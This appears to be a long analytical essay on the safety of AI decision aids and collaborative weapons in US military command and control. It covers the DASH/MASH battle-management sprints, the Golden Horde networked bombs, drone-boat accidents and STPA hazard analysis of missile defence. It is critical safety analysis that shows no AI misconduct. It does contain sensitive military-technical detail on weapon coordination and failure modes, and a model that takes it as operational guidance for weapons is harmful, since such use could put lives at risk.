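Checking also reduces the time saved. If an operator needs one minute to check each plan, then by the general's figures, checking all ten brings the total to just over ten minutes instead of 16, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Checking only the first brings it to 68 seconds, about 14 times as fast. Most of the gain therefore depends on trusting the software's ranking. The general expected to keep a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, but Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder for that person to catch and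 take more expertise to correct.

DASH 3 has the most impressive figures. Its tools planned routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft for crews from the US, Canada and Britain. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. If the scoring was fair, a crew would have been much better off with that tool.

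This comparison has some problems. It sets the best tool against people's overall performance, and the other tools' results are not public. An air force can buy the best tool, but it should test that tool again on new scenarios, since its result may have been partly luck. Henley does not explain who judged the plans or how many there were. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent. The article describes the tools as up to 90 per cent faster, but 90 per cent off 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, rather than the reported time of under one minute.

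Weather is a bigger gap, given the cloud error in DASH 2. Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus of DASH 3. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully represent it, so people entered effects such as airfield closures by hand. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, by contrast, the host squadron's commander calls weather data a key focus. Crews clearly had to deal with some weather, but the published results do not show that the tools had learned to match sensors to weather conditions. Organisers also watched for hallucinations and saw none, which is encouraging, but without the number of plans it is hard to say how rare they must be.

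SIGNAL Media also quotes Ohlund's definition of a human on the loop, in which the computer makes, sorts and prioritises all the recommendations and the person "will then just make some final decisions". The term usually means that the system acts unless a person stops it. Under Ohlund's definition, nothing happens without the person's approval, but the person no longer helps to work out the options. The operator would therefore struggle to notice that the best option was missing from the list, or that the target should not be on it.

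### Linking the tools together

MASH joined the three functions into one process. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that one tool recommended possible actions against a target, the next ranked weapons for those actions, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other resources. The tools in a run came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

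Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each of three steps gives a usable result 97 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are usable 91 per cent of the time. That figure falls to 73 per cent if each step is usable 90 per cent of the time, and to 34 per cent at 70 per cent per step. A later tool could catch some earlier mistakes, but only if its designers gave it the necessary information and the option to reject its input, because a tool that only ranks weapons will rank them even when the target is wrong.

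The only speed figure for MASH comes from one battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before. With the tools, the team could complete five or six in that time, though it had also had a week's practice by then. In July 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that initial trends resembled the earlier successes (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

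The Air Force sees the common interface as a way to replace one company's tool with a better one. This avoids dependence on a single supplier, but each replacement creates a new combination of tools. If seven teams each offered a tool for all three steps, there would be 343 possible chains. A common interface ensures that a number arrives in the right format, but a confidence of 90 per cent may still mean different things in two companies' software. The cruisers Hue City and Vicksburg had this kind of trouble in 1998, when the Navy combined systems from different suppliers.

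Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) dates the next sprint to July 2026. Henley reports that the organisers again compared unaided runs with assisted ones, and that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during a run. Those changes are a good test for learned software because a permissible option may suddenly become forbidden. Henley gives no results for the sprint. An Air Force officer told Henley that the framework was meant to move tools to classified networks once a sprint had validated them. A tool could pass on speed and plan quality without being tested on a misidentified target.

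### What the manufacturers have demonstrated

The Air Force compared its tools with unaided crews, but public accounts of the manufacturers' 2026 demonstrations contain only descriptions of what happened and the companies' opinions of how well it went.

In February, Ultra I&C (2026) announced a live demonstration with a Marine Corps support unit in San Diego. An aircraft standing in for a drone carried equipment that picked up radio and radar signals. The company's Rain software fused these signals with geospatial data, tagged a vessel as a potential threat and classified it. Another Ultra I&C product sent this information to every node and operator and offered a commander options for dealing with the vessel. According to the company, software did all the detection, classification and recommendation, and people kept the final decision.

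The trial showed a complete chain from sensor to recommendation working with a real aircraft. Ultra I&C, which paid for its own part of the work, also claims a shorter kill chain and less risk to troops, but it published no timings or error rates. The number of other vessels the software examined also matters. If it examined 200 harmless ones and wrongly tagged 1 per cent of them, the commander and every node would have received two false threats alongside the real one.

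Lockheed Martin's demonstrations were closer to missile defence. ExecutiveBiz (2026) summarises the company's statements about Valiant Shield 2026, a US military exercise in the Pacific. A Lockheed application combined live and simulated data from several systems, including IBCS and the Aegis system for Guam. It used AI to compare ways of engaging ballistic, hypersonic and air threats, recommended responses to operators, and could then send digital directions to the weapon systems. The demonstration shows that the application could exchange data with a wide range of systems. The summary omits how many recommendations were correct and which were based on live tracks rather than simulated ones.

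In August, Lockheed Martin (2026) followed this with a prototype battle manager for Guam, which it demonstrated in a simulated setting at Fort Bliss, Texas. The prototype merges data from the island's planned defence systems into a single air picture and recommends shots. ExecutiveBiz reports the company's statement that the software met all demonstration criteria, but does not list the criteria. It adds that the underlying platform selects shots using an algorithm derived from thousands of simulations. Simulations can cover far more attacks than live firings, but if every object in them was correctly identified, they did not include cases in which a friendly aircraft was mistaken for a target.

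The Guam prototype could help with this problem because it takes in air tasking orders and airspace control orders, which set out the planned flights and the routes friendly aircraft should use. Gettysburg's watch team did not understand how the jets would return. Software that compared each track with an up-to-date flight schedule would have evidence independent of IFF and radar. Lockheed could test this by simulating a friendly jet with a dead transponder on a planned return route and counting how often the software still recommends shooting it down.

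## Golden Horde and weapons that divide targets among themselves

The tools in the Air Force's sprints gave recommendations to a person, but in an earlier programme called Golden Horde, software on the weapons chose among targets after release. Between December 2020 and May 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory dropped groups of bombs that exchanged data in flight and divided targets among themselves under preloaded rules. On the first flight, the software identified the two most important targets, but neither bomb flew to them.

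The weapon was a modified Boeing Small Diameter Bomb with a radio, a processor and a seeker that detects GPS jammers. The laboratory used it as a test bed and did not intend to field it. Official accounts describe preset behaviours and do not mention machine learning. A learned component that chose targets better would still depend on the same radio links and connection to the bomb's navigation system.

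### What preloaded rules can constrain

Before a mission, a planner loads rules of engagement onto the weapons. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Golden Horde Colosseum*, these rules define the acceptable options and what should happen if the software finds none. The weapons also carry a playbook of preset group behaviours, or "plays", which the software switches on or off when certain conditions arise. In AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate*, Colonel Garry Haase, who ran the laboratory's munitions directorate, gives the example of a new threat appearing while the weapons are in flight. Two weapons leave the group to attack it, and the others continue to the primary target.

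The laboratory calls the weapons semi-autonomous because a person selects their targets or groups of targets during planning. The more broadly the planner defines a group, the more the software decides. It has very little to decide if the planner specifies "the radar at this position", but if the планner specifies "any GPS jammer in this valley", it must work out what is a jammer and which one to attack.

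Janes reports that the system "cannot violate" its rules. That may be true of the program's logic, but the program can only apply a rule to the data it has. Some drivers carry small GPS jammers to hide from their employers' tracking. If a delivery van carrying one enters the valley, the software could select the van without breaking the rule. A limit on where the weapons may strike is more reliable because it does not depend on identifying anything. It does depend on the bomb's navigation being accurate, which is harder to achieve when someone is jamming GPS.

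Rules also go out of date. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the bombs will not find targets that fail to meet the preset criteria. This protects people and objects the planner never approved for attack, but it does not help if an ambulance parks beside an approved target after release, unless the planner wrote a rule for that case and the seeker can recognise an ambulance.

A message sent in flight could correct an outdated rule. On the last of the three flights, a ground station directed the bombs to a new high-priority target. A few months later, Sprague (2021) wrote in *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* that the weapons engage only targets a person selected during mission planning. The laboratory has not explained whether the new target was already on an approved list or updates from the ground were an exception to this restriction.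 If they were an exception, one mistaken message could send the whole group to the wrong place.

### Three flights in five months

| Date | Bombs | New aims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | Two, from one F-16 | Exchange data and choose targets under the rules | The software chose targets, but the bombs hit a failsafe location |
| 19 February 2021 | Four | Coordinate a larger group and time its strikes together | The bombs responded to a target that appeared in flight and hit several targets in a synchronised attack |
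| 25 May 2021 | Six, from two F-16s | Connect six bombs and a ground station, accept a new target in flight, time two bombs to hit one target together | The laboratory reported that it met all three aims |

The table follows the Air Force Research Laboratory's own reports. *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) adds that the timing algorithm handled the two-on-one attack in May without software changes, which is modest evidence that the algorithm was not written for just one scenario.

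Other software did change. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reports that the laboratory updated the weapons as the series went on, so the February and May flights did not test the same system. Even if they had, two successes would not show that the system was reliable, because one that failed half the time would succeed twice in a row one time in four.

### The decision that did not reach the navigation system

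The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) describes what happened in December. The two bombs quickly established radio contact, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. Using the preloaded rules, the collaboration software determined that the jammer was not the highest-priority target and identified the two targets that ranked highest. The software was then supposed to send guidance commands to each bomb's navigation system, but an "improper weapon software load" prevented this. Without new target positions, the bombs went to the failsafe location.

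The programme's principal investigator was "very pleased" with the results, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the bombs had failed to hit the right target. Both reactions are reasonable, as the investigator wanted to know whether the bombs could communicate and choose, and they could. But anyone who judged the bombs only by their radio messages would have concluded that the whole mission had worked. A safety case therefore has to cover every step from the decision to the weapon's impact. In a comparable fault on USS Gettysburg, IFF replies that the ship received did not always reach the shared track.

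The fault would be harder to handle if it affected only one bomb in six. The other five would follow a plan that showed the sixth bomb's target as covered, so none of them would go there. One safeguard is for each navigation system to report the destination it is actually steering towards, so the group can compare it with the plan. Having the collaboration software repeat the assignment isn't enough, because in December the assignment was correct.

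The failure was also one of configuration control, the work of recording which software and data belong on each unit and checking that they are there. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a similar gap, since nobody had loaded its Mode 1 IFF codes. Groups make such mistakes more likely to matter. If each bomb independently has a 1 per cent chance of a bad load, the chance that at least one of six has a bad load is

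1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9 per cent.

If a crew copies one file to all six bombs, the chance falls back to 1 per cent, but any fault would then be in every bomb. Comparing the bombs with one another would not reveal it, because they would all match.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021) reports that, before the February flight, the team corrected the software and verified it in hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which real weapon electronics respond to a simulated flight. This is the right kind of test for a command that gets lost between two components, but it cannot show that a ground crew later installs the tested version under the wing. To confirm that, the crew needs to check the loaded aircraft, preferably by verifying that the navigation system receives a harmless test command.

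### Failsafes that depend on their surroundings

The failsafe worked in December. The bombs fell at a place the planners had chosen, on a range where they could keep people away. A bomb cannot stop and wait for instructions, so in a war it would need somewhere to fall that was within reach from wherever the fault occurred and empty when the bomb arrived, perhaps hours after the planner picked the place. If all six bombs in a group have the same fault, they may all land on a spot the planner chose with one bomb in mind.

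Stopping can cause problems even for boats, although it seems a much safer response. In May 2025, during trials off California, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril software. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that more than a dozen of them automatically idled. According to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which quotes the same report, the boats had rejected their inputs and became a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them in. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

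The next incident, on 23 June, involved a boat under tow. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the boat's engine. The boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

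According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects. This is a sensible rule for avoiding collisions in open water, but because the boat was tied to another boat, it made the engine pull against the tow. The captain had no way to take control. The boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

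In July, one drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. It cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both this and the June incident to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. Golden Horde's bombs had failed at a similar interface, between the decision-making software and the guidance system.

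Reuters does not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one. If the moving boat's software relied on the other boat to report its position or keep moving predictably, a stalled boat would be hard for it to handle. If it relied on the moving boat's own sensors, either the sensors or the software missed a large object directly ahead. The cause matters because these failures would need different remedies.

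### Different data and lost contact

The Golden Horde accounts describe bombs that established contact on every flight. They do not describe what happened, or would happen, when bombs held different data. A hypothetical rule shows the difficulty. The nearer of two bombs takes the more important target, and the other takes the second. Both bombs approach at 200 metres per second, and each receives the other's position one second late.

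| | Distance of bomb A | Distance of bomb B | Bomb that should take the main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 10.0 km | 10.1 km | A |
| Data on bomb A | 10.0 km | 10.3 km | A |
| Data on bomb B | 10.2 km | 10.1 km | B |

Each bomb has up-to-date data about itself and old data about the other, so each calculates that it is nearer to the main target. Both fly there, and neither attacks the second target. Young's proposal for ships that independently compute the best shooter had the same weakness. Engineers can fix this case by making both bombs calculate from the same time-stamped reports, but the bombs can disagree again as soon as one misses a report.

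The bombs could instead exchange plans and act only once both have confirmed, but over an unreliable radio link this cannot guarantee that they act together. If bomb A proposes a plan and bomb B confirms it, B needs an acknowledgement that its confirmation arrived, A then needs one for that acknowledgement, and so on without end. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. To prove that no exchange of messages can give the guarantee, suppose that some exchange does, and take the shortest one. The guarantee would have to hold even if the last message were lost, so the exchange would work without that message and would not be the shortest.

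In practice, repeating messages makes disagreement rare, but designers still have to choose whether a weapon carries on or stops when it receives nothing, as they do for a launcher that loses its link to the operator. A bomb that goes to its failsafe location whenever permission stops arriving has the further drawback that an enemy can defeat the attack by jamming the radio.

Losing contact can also cause a group of bombs to break a rule that each bomb obeys. Suppose a planner allows no more than two bombs on a bridge because there are houses nearby. If a group of four splits into two pairs that cannot reach each other, each pair may assign two bombs to the bridge. Four bombs would then hit it, even though each pair kept to the limit according to its own data. A limit on the whole group is dependable only if it still holds after a split, for instance because the planner permitted only two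 of the bombs to attack the bridge.

Sprague says the programme meant to assess weapons under conditions that included severely degraded connectivity. The clearest public claim of such a test concerns a different system. Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that in September 2026 Lockheed Martin demonstrated a group of defensive drones that form a barrier against an attacking group. The company says the formation kept working when some drones temporarily lost their connection. This is encouraging, but the report does not give the number of drones or the length of the interruptions. Holding a formation is also easier than dividing targets, because a drone that drifts slightly out of place can correct itself when the link returns.

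### From live drops to simulation

The bombs used a mesh network, in which each unit can relay messages for the others, according to DVIDS's *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs*. A bomb that loses one link may therefore still reach the others. Coordination depends on which bombs can communicate, directly or through others. Two bombs have two possible groupings, connected or separated, while four have 15 and six have 203.

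Testers would not need to fly all 203. Only 11 patterns, such as a group of four and a group of two, would remain if the bombs were interchangeable. They are not quite interchangeable, because they have different positions and targets. Timing may also matter, since a split just before the group settles on a plan may have different effects from one just after. Three flights with working radios covered very few of these conditions.

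The Air Force never planned to test Golden Horde fully with live drops. It cancelled one flight of collaborative decoys and another of decoys and bombs together, and moved the work to the Colosseum, a set of test tools that includes software simulations, real electronics in simulated flights, and small drones standing in for weapons. Defense News (2021) reports that General Arnold Bunch, then head of Air Force Materiel Command, called live tests costly and labour-intensive. Haase added that test ranges find it harder to track everything as the number of weapons grows. Six companies, a Georgia Tech team and a government team joined the first round of virtual competitions.

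Simulation suits this problem. Trying all 203 splits at 100 different moments takes 20,300 runs, which 100 computers can finish in under three and a half hours if each run takes a minute. But all the runs share the same assumptions. In a purely digital simulation of the December flight, the weapons would probably have hit their targets, because the programmers would have given them the correct software.

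By November 2022, the Air Force was closing Golden Horde. DefenseScoop's *AFRL’s Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration* quotes an official who hoped the simulations would help engineers design collaboration into future weapons from the start.

### Larger groups in 2026

Public tests now involve more vehicles and far more flights. The British defence laboratory Dstl reports that the Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with a group of eight drones. Applied Intuition, one of the companies involved, made more than 200 test flights, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*. In the demonstration described in that article, two drones scouted ahead while the others tracked targets, and a human operator gave permission before a simulated strike. Two hundred flights could reveal many faults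 that three would miss, but neither account gives the number of flights that went wrong.

Some tests have used live weapons. Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công* reports that, in a Florida demonstration by the company Auterion, three armed drones shared data and destroyed three separate targets that an operator had designated. On 12 November 2026, an uncrewed vehicle in Germany launched 18 drones that attacked a target autonomously, according to TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze*. Both tests succeeded on prepared ranges against targets the organisers had set out, but they do not show how the software would treat a vehicle that should not be attacked.

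The Navy has also armed the type of drone boat that Manson's book identifies in the towing accident. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* describes a July 2026 test in which sailors sent one with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned ship. The boat worked as designed, but the test did not involve collaboration because it used only one boat against one stationary target.

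Golden Horde's lessons also went to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. One prototype crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), from the manufacturer General Atomics, attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed after about six weeks with changed software. The fault was unrelated to collaboration, but a group of aircraft still depends on its members flying reliably to carry out its plan.

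On 26 October, several of these aircraft flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against airborne targets, using software from Shield AI, one of the companies from the Colosseum. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* adds that the company expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Overnight updates would deliver fixes sooner, but whereas Golden Horde had nine weeks between its failed flight and the next one, they would leave only a few hours to check that every aircraft has the right version and that the new version still works with the rest of the group.

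## The hazard analysis of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System

In 2005, shortly before the Ballistic Missile Defense System was deployed and field tested, the US Missile Defense Agency's analysts searched its design for ways an interceptor might launch unintentionally. Golden Horde's engineers learned of a lost command when their bombs missed on a test range, but waiting for a test to reveal how an interceptor might launch by mistake would have been too dangerous. The analysts used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had recently developed. Published accounts of the assessment do not mention machine learning, but engineers have since applied STPA to systems that contain it.

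### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The system connects radars, ships, command centres and ground-based interceptors so that the US can attack a ballistic missile in any phase of its flight. Separate programmes had developed many of these elements, and each had its own safety work. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, explain that connecting them created risks that this work did not cover. For example, a false track from an old warning radar matters much more once the radar's data can lead to a launch. Pereira was the agency's safety officer for the system, and Lee and Howard worked for the engineering company Safeware.

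Many traditional safety analyses trace the effects of a broken part. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, describe an accident that such an analysis would miss. A US Navy pilot, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot and the software both did what they were supposed to do, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

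Analysing each part of a system separately works if the parts behave the same way alone as together. This is roughly true of many simple machines, but much less true of a network in which one computer's output changes what another does.

### The four steps

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not a part has broken. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, sets out four steps:

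1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome to prevent, such as the death of someone on one's own side or the failure of the mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, for instance that the system must not launch an interceptor unintentionally.
2. Draw the control structure. This diagram shows who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. A commander trains and instructs operators, operators direct the fire-control software, and the software sends commands to a launch station.
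3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts ask whether it would be hazardous to omit it, to give it wrongly, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or hold it too long.
4. Trace the causes. Analysts look for reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command, and why a correct command might not take effect.

The fourth step relies on the controller's process model, which is the information it has about the state of whatever it controls. This information can be an operator's beliefs or a few values stored in a computer. A controller with a wrong process model can give a harmful command while following its rules correctly. On USS Gettysburg, the crew's process model was wrong because they believed IFF was working when it was not. McCarthy used the accident model behind STPA to study the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado.

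### The command to enable firing

The real control structure is secret, so Pereira and colleagues use a fictional missile interceptor system as their example. Leveson (2011) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that the fictional system's problems resemble some that the analysts found in the real one.

In the fictional system, fire-control software sends a "fire enable" command to the launch station. The station rejects any launch order until it receives this command. The table shows the third step applied to this command, with an unintended launch as the hazard.

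| Fault in the command | Could it contribute to an unintended launch? |
|---|---|
| Not given | No, because the station keeps rejecting launch orders |
| Given wrongly | Yes, because the station will accept a mistaken launch order |
| Given too early | Yes, because the station accepts orders for longer than necessary |
| Given too late | No, it only delays the launch |
| Out of order with "fire disable" | Yes, because the station may stay enabled |
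| Stopped too soon | Does not apply to a single command |

These answers depend on the hazard being analyzed. If the hazard were an enemy warhead getting through, a missing or late command would be among the most dangerous faults. Reducing one hazard can also increase the other, since an extra confirmation before "fire enable" makes a mistaken launch less likely but a late one more likely.

A narrow definition of the hazard can also leave out friendly fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado launched on purpose, so an analysis of unintended launches might not have covered its mistake. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) describes the unsafe action more broadly, as giving "fire enable" when there is no threat.

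Pereira and colleagues trace two causes of a wrong "fire enable" command. The first is a case the designers overlooked. The software sends the command when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track. It can mark a track inactive after a period without radar data, after the predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed intercept. Operators can switch off any of these rules, but if they switch off all three, no track ever becomes inactive. A mistaken "weapons free" would then enable the launch station immediately, even if the last real object had disappeared hours earlier. The specification did not clearly define "active", so the analysts in the example had to ask the developers.

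Leveson would correct the software here, because a warning not to switch off all three rules would still leave safety dependent on operators never making that mistake.

The second cause is delayed feedback. Crews periodically test the system with a simulator in place of an interceptor, and the launch station reports whether it is connected only to simulators or also to live interceptors. When this changes, the report takes time to reach the fire-control software. If it takes five seconds and a test program sends one command per second, up to five commands meant for a simulator could reach a station with a live interceptor.

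In both cases, every component works as its designers intended. Leveson's essay adds a third case, which may involve a fault. The software sends "fire enable", then receives information that the object is friendly and sends "fire disable" over a different channel. Suppose it sends "disable" four seconds after "enable". If "enable" takes six seconds to arrive and "disable" takes one, the launch station receives "disable" at five seconds and "enable" at six. The station is then ready to accept a launch order, although the software's last command was to disable it.

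Numbering the commands would let the station ignore an older one that arrived late. The station should also report its state back, in case "fire disable" never arrives. If that report is lost too, the fire-control software has to treat the station's state as unknown. Leveson illustrates the same problem with a power source behind a door. The rule should require the power to be off unless the door is known to be closed. A rule that requires the power to be off only when the door is open does not cover the case where the door's position is unknown.

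### What the analysts found

For the real assessment, the team used worksheets with a space for each way a control action could be unsafe and prompts to look for missing commands between components. For each possible problem, the analysts checked whether the requirements called for a safeguard, whether the design contained it and whether anyone had tested it. If the safeguards were inadequate, the analysts recommended changes to the design, to maintenance or test procedures, or to what operators should do.

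The method also covers management decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a command authority cuts back training, which makes operators less able to prevent an unintended launch.

Pereira and colleagues do not report how many problems they found or describe any real one, but they conclude that the assessment gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept. Leveson's book reports several previously unknown scenarios for an unintended launch, some of which involved no component failure. Extensive earlier analyses of the individual elements had missed them. The agency used the results to plan fixes it considered necessary before deployment and field testing.

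The strongest claim is in Leveson's 2019 slides, *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*. They say that two people unfamiliar with the system worked for five months and found so many paths to an unintended launch that deployment was "delayed six months". Neither the 2006 paper nor the 2011 book mentions a delay. A delay is plausible because the book refers to fixes before deployment, but a programme of this size can be delayed for several reasons at once.

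The claim of new scenarios is better supported than the claim of a delay, though it too comes from people with a stake in the method. If the slides are right, the assessment took only ten person-months, which is very little for a national missile defence. But it started late, which limited what it could achieve. A design is harder to change once the equipment exists, so analysts are more likely to recommend a workaround.

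### Comparison with fault trees

A fault tree traces an accident back to the events that could cause it. An "and" gate requires all the events below it to happen, while an "or" gate requires only one. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an "and" gate.

Take the case of the track that never becomes inactive. Suppose operators switch off all three rules in one shift out of 200 and enter "weapons free" by mistake in one out of 1,000. If these are independent, both happen in the same shift with a probability of

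1/200 × 1/1,000 = 1/200,000.

But crews may switch off the rules for an exercise in which they also practise entering "weapons free". If all the mistaken entries happen during such exercises, the combination occurs once in 1,000 shifts, or 200 times as often, but the tree would look the same.

An analyst could include the three switched-off rules in a fault tree, but Pereira and colleagues object that the technique doesn't help analysts think of such an event, so the quality of the tree depends on the analyst's experience. STPA provides prompts for every command, which probably makes oversights less common. The analyst still needs some imagination to see how an unsafe command could arise.

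Leveson's book describes a comparison of STPA with fault tree analysis on a Japanese cargo spacecraft for the International Space Station. NASA had reviewed the existing fault trees because a collision could kill astronauts. Engineers using STPA found every cause in those trees and others, mostly involving software, human error and interactions between components. If the engineers had already seen the trees, finding the same causes would have been easier, but that would not explain the additional ones.

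The slides also describe Navy escort vessels with automatic positioning, which had collided twice in tests. An STPA study found scenarios that the standard analysis had missed, but an admiral rejected the findings, saying that the Navy's probabilistic method had worked for 40 years. Within two months of entering service, a vessel hit a submarine in one of the predicted scenarios. The prediction is better evidence than an explanation after the accident would have been, but this account comes only from Leveson.

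Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has found everything the older methods found, and more, in all of the many comparisons so far. Such a perfect record calls for some caution. Most of these comparisons count causes, and a longer list is more useful only if the extra causes matter. For one recalled medical device, the slides list more than 175 causes of accidents found with STPA and about 70 found with an older method. Nine of the causes found with STPA related to the adverse event.

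*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more independent test, in which about 20 experts from regulators, NASA and the UN's aviation agency applied STPA to real aviation systems. They found flaws that professional teams using standard methods had overlooked, and learned of the actual safety incidents only afterwards. Most also thought that STPA would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably, but they already knew why those aircraft had crashed. The findings come from surveys, nobody carried out a full certification with STPA, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

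### Ranking the results and trusting the diagram

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk*, a 2021 MIT thesis, tries to connect these scenarios to the risk matrix that the Department of Defense uses to rank hazards by severity and likelihood. It also points out that the matrix overlooks hazards that nobody can quantify.

Leveson has good reason to distrust probabilities here, because software does not wear out at random, and an overlooked case produces the same wrong command every time its conditions arise. But a manager who has 40 scenarios and money for ten fixes still has to choose. Pereira and colleagues suggest giving priority to the control actions that do most to keep the system out of a hazardous state. This is sensible, although it may put a severe but extremely rare problem ahead of a common one. Analysts can use STPA to find the scenarios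 and then estimate likelihoods where they have data.

*A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007) applies a different method to the same missile-defence system. The method links one system's outputs to the next system's inputs, uses software to search the resulting network for paths to an accident, and combines rough ratings of likelihood.

Pereira and colleagues see an advantage in STPA having a clear end, when the analysts have examined every control action. With 30 commands and four ways for each to be unsafe, the analysts have 120 questions to answer for each hazard. But the analysis covers only what is in their diagram, so if they left out a maintenance computer that can also send "fire enable", they could answer all 120 questions and miss it. Thomas and Van Houdt add that teams typically need an experienced facilitator, and that reading about the method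 is not enough to learn it.

### Networks that change who is in control

The fictional system has one fire-control computer and one launch station, so its diagram stays the same. In a network like IBCS, control of a launcher can pass from one unit to another. If five command posts can each take control of any of eight launchers, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 ways to divide the launchers among them. Analysts cannot draw a diagram for each, but they can draw a general one with a current controller and a next controller, and study the handover between them.

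Suppose command post A transfers control of a launcher to command post B. If A gives up control before B takes over, neither can send "fire disable". If B takes over before A gives up control, A may disable the launcher while B enables it. Both posts could follow their own procedures correctly in either case.

Redmond treats hazards from reconfiguration as a separate class. Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends STPA to cover gaps, overlaps and transfers of authority between controllers. The extension revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft had missed. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* used it to study how poor coordination between aircraft could break the laser link they rely on.

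Such an analysis is reliable only if it accurately describes how the network may rearrange itself. If a unit can join under rules that the analysts have not seen, their general diagram may not describe the network once that unit has joined.

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, the Norwegian researchers Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) tried a related extension on training for drone operators. They studied crews that managed up to three drones, which used machine vision for surveillance. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when links failed, but operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion. Frequent alerts also made them miss cues, and they were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise. The researchers recommended clearer displays of authority and more scenario-based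 training. They studied only a small training programme and did not compare the method with another, but a fire-control crew could easily have the same confusion about authority.

### When the controller is a trained model

Analysts can look up how conventional software decides that a track is active, but they cannot do this with a neural network. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that the steps of STPA need to be reinterpreted for controllers trained by trial and error.

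Retraining can also change a classifier's behaviour without changing any box or arrow in the diagram. For example, analysts might require that the classifier never label an object hostile merely because an IFF reply is missing. This requirement still applies after retraining, but the old test results no longer show that the classifier meets it. STPA can help engineers decide what to test, but they must repeat the tests for each new version. Designers can also add a run-time monitor, as in the neural-network control system that *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines.

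Analysts can include the retraining itself in the control structure, which may cover development as well as operations. Releasing a new version is then a control action like any other:

- If the developers do not release it, a known fault stays in service.
- If they release it wrongly, a unit may receive a classifier trained for a different radar.
- If they release it too early, it may reach units before anyone has tested it with the rest of the network.
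- If they stop the rollout too soon, some units keep the old version and may label the same aircraft differently.

The developers also need feedback from the field. If fault reports reach only the crew, as on Gettysburg, the developers' process model of the classifier will remain wrong.

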